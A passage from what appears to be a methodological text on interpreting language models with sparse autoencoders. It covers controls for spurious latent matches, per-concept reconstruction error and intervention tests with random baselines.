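An experimenter who searches thousands of latents for a particular concept needs a separate control for chance matches. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) compared 512 highly active latents from a small language model with artificial copies, which had similar correlations with one another but no independent link to whether a film review was positive. Only 129 latents passed a test designed to keep false discoveries to about 10%. Enkhbayar calls the rest noise or spurious correlations, but a latent can also fail this test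 because it represents something other than sentiment.

Every count should be reported with the reconstruction error, preferably broken down by concept, because an overall figure of 71% can hide the loss of nearly all the rare features. One way to check for this loss is to train a classifier for each concept on the difference between the original activations and the reconstruction. If the classifier succeeds, the latents do not capture some of the information about that concept, so their counts leave it out.

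Finally, the experimenter should intervene on the units. Switching off a latent for dogs should impair the network's handling of dogs but not of cats, and any comparison with neurons should use interventions that remove the same amount of the target concept. Switching off the absorbed "animal" latent would reveal the absorption, because the network would still treat dogs as animals. Interventions also need the random baselines, because a partly random SAE did well at causal editing.
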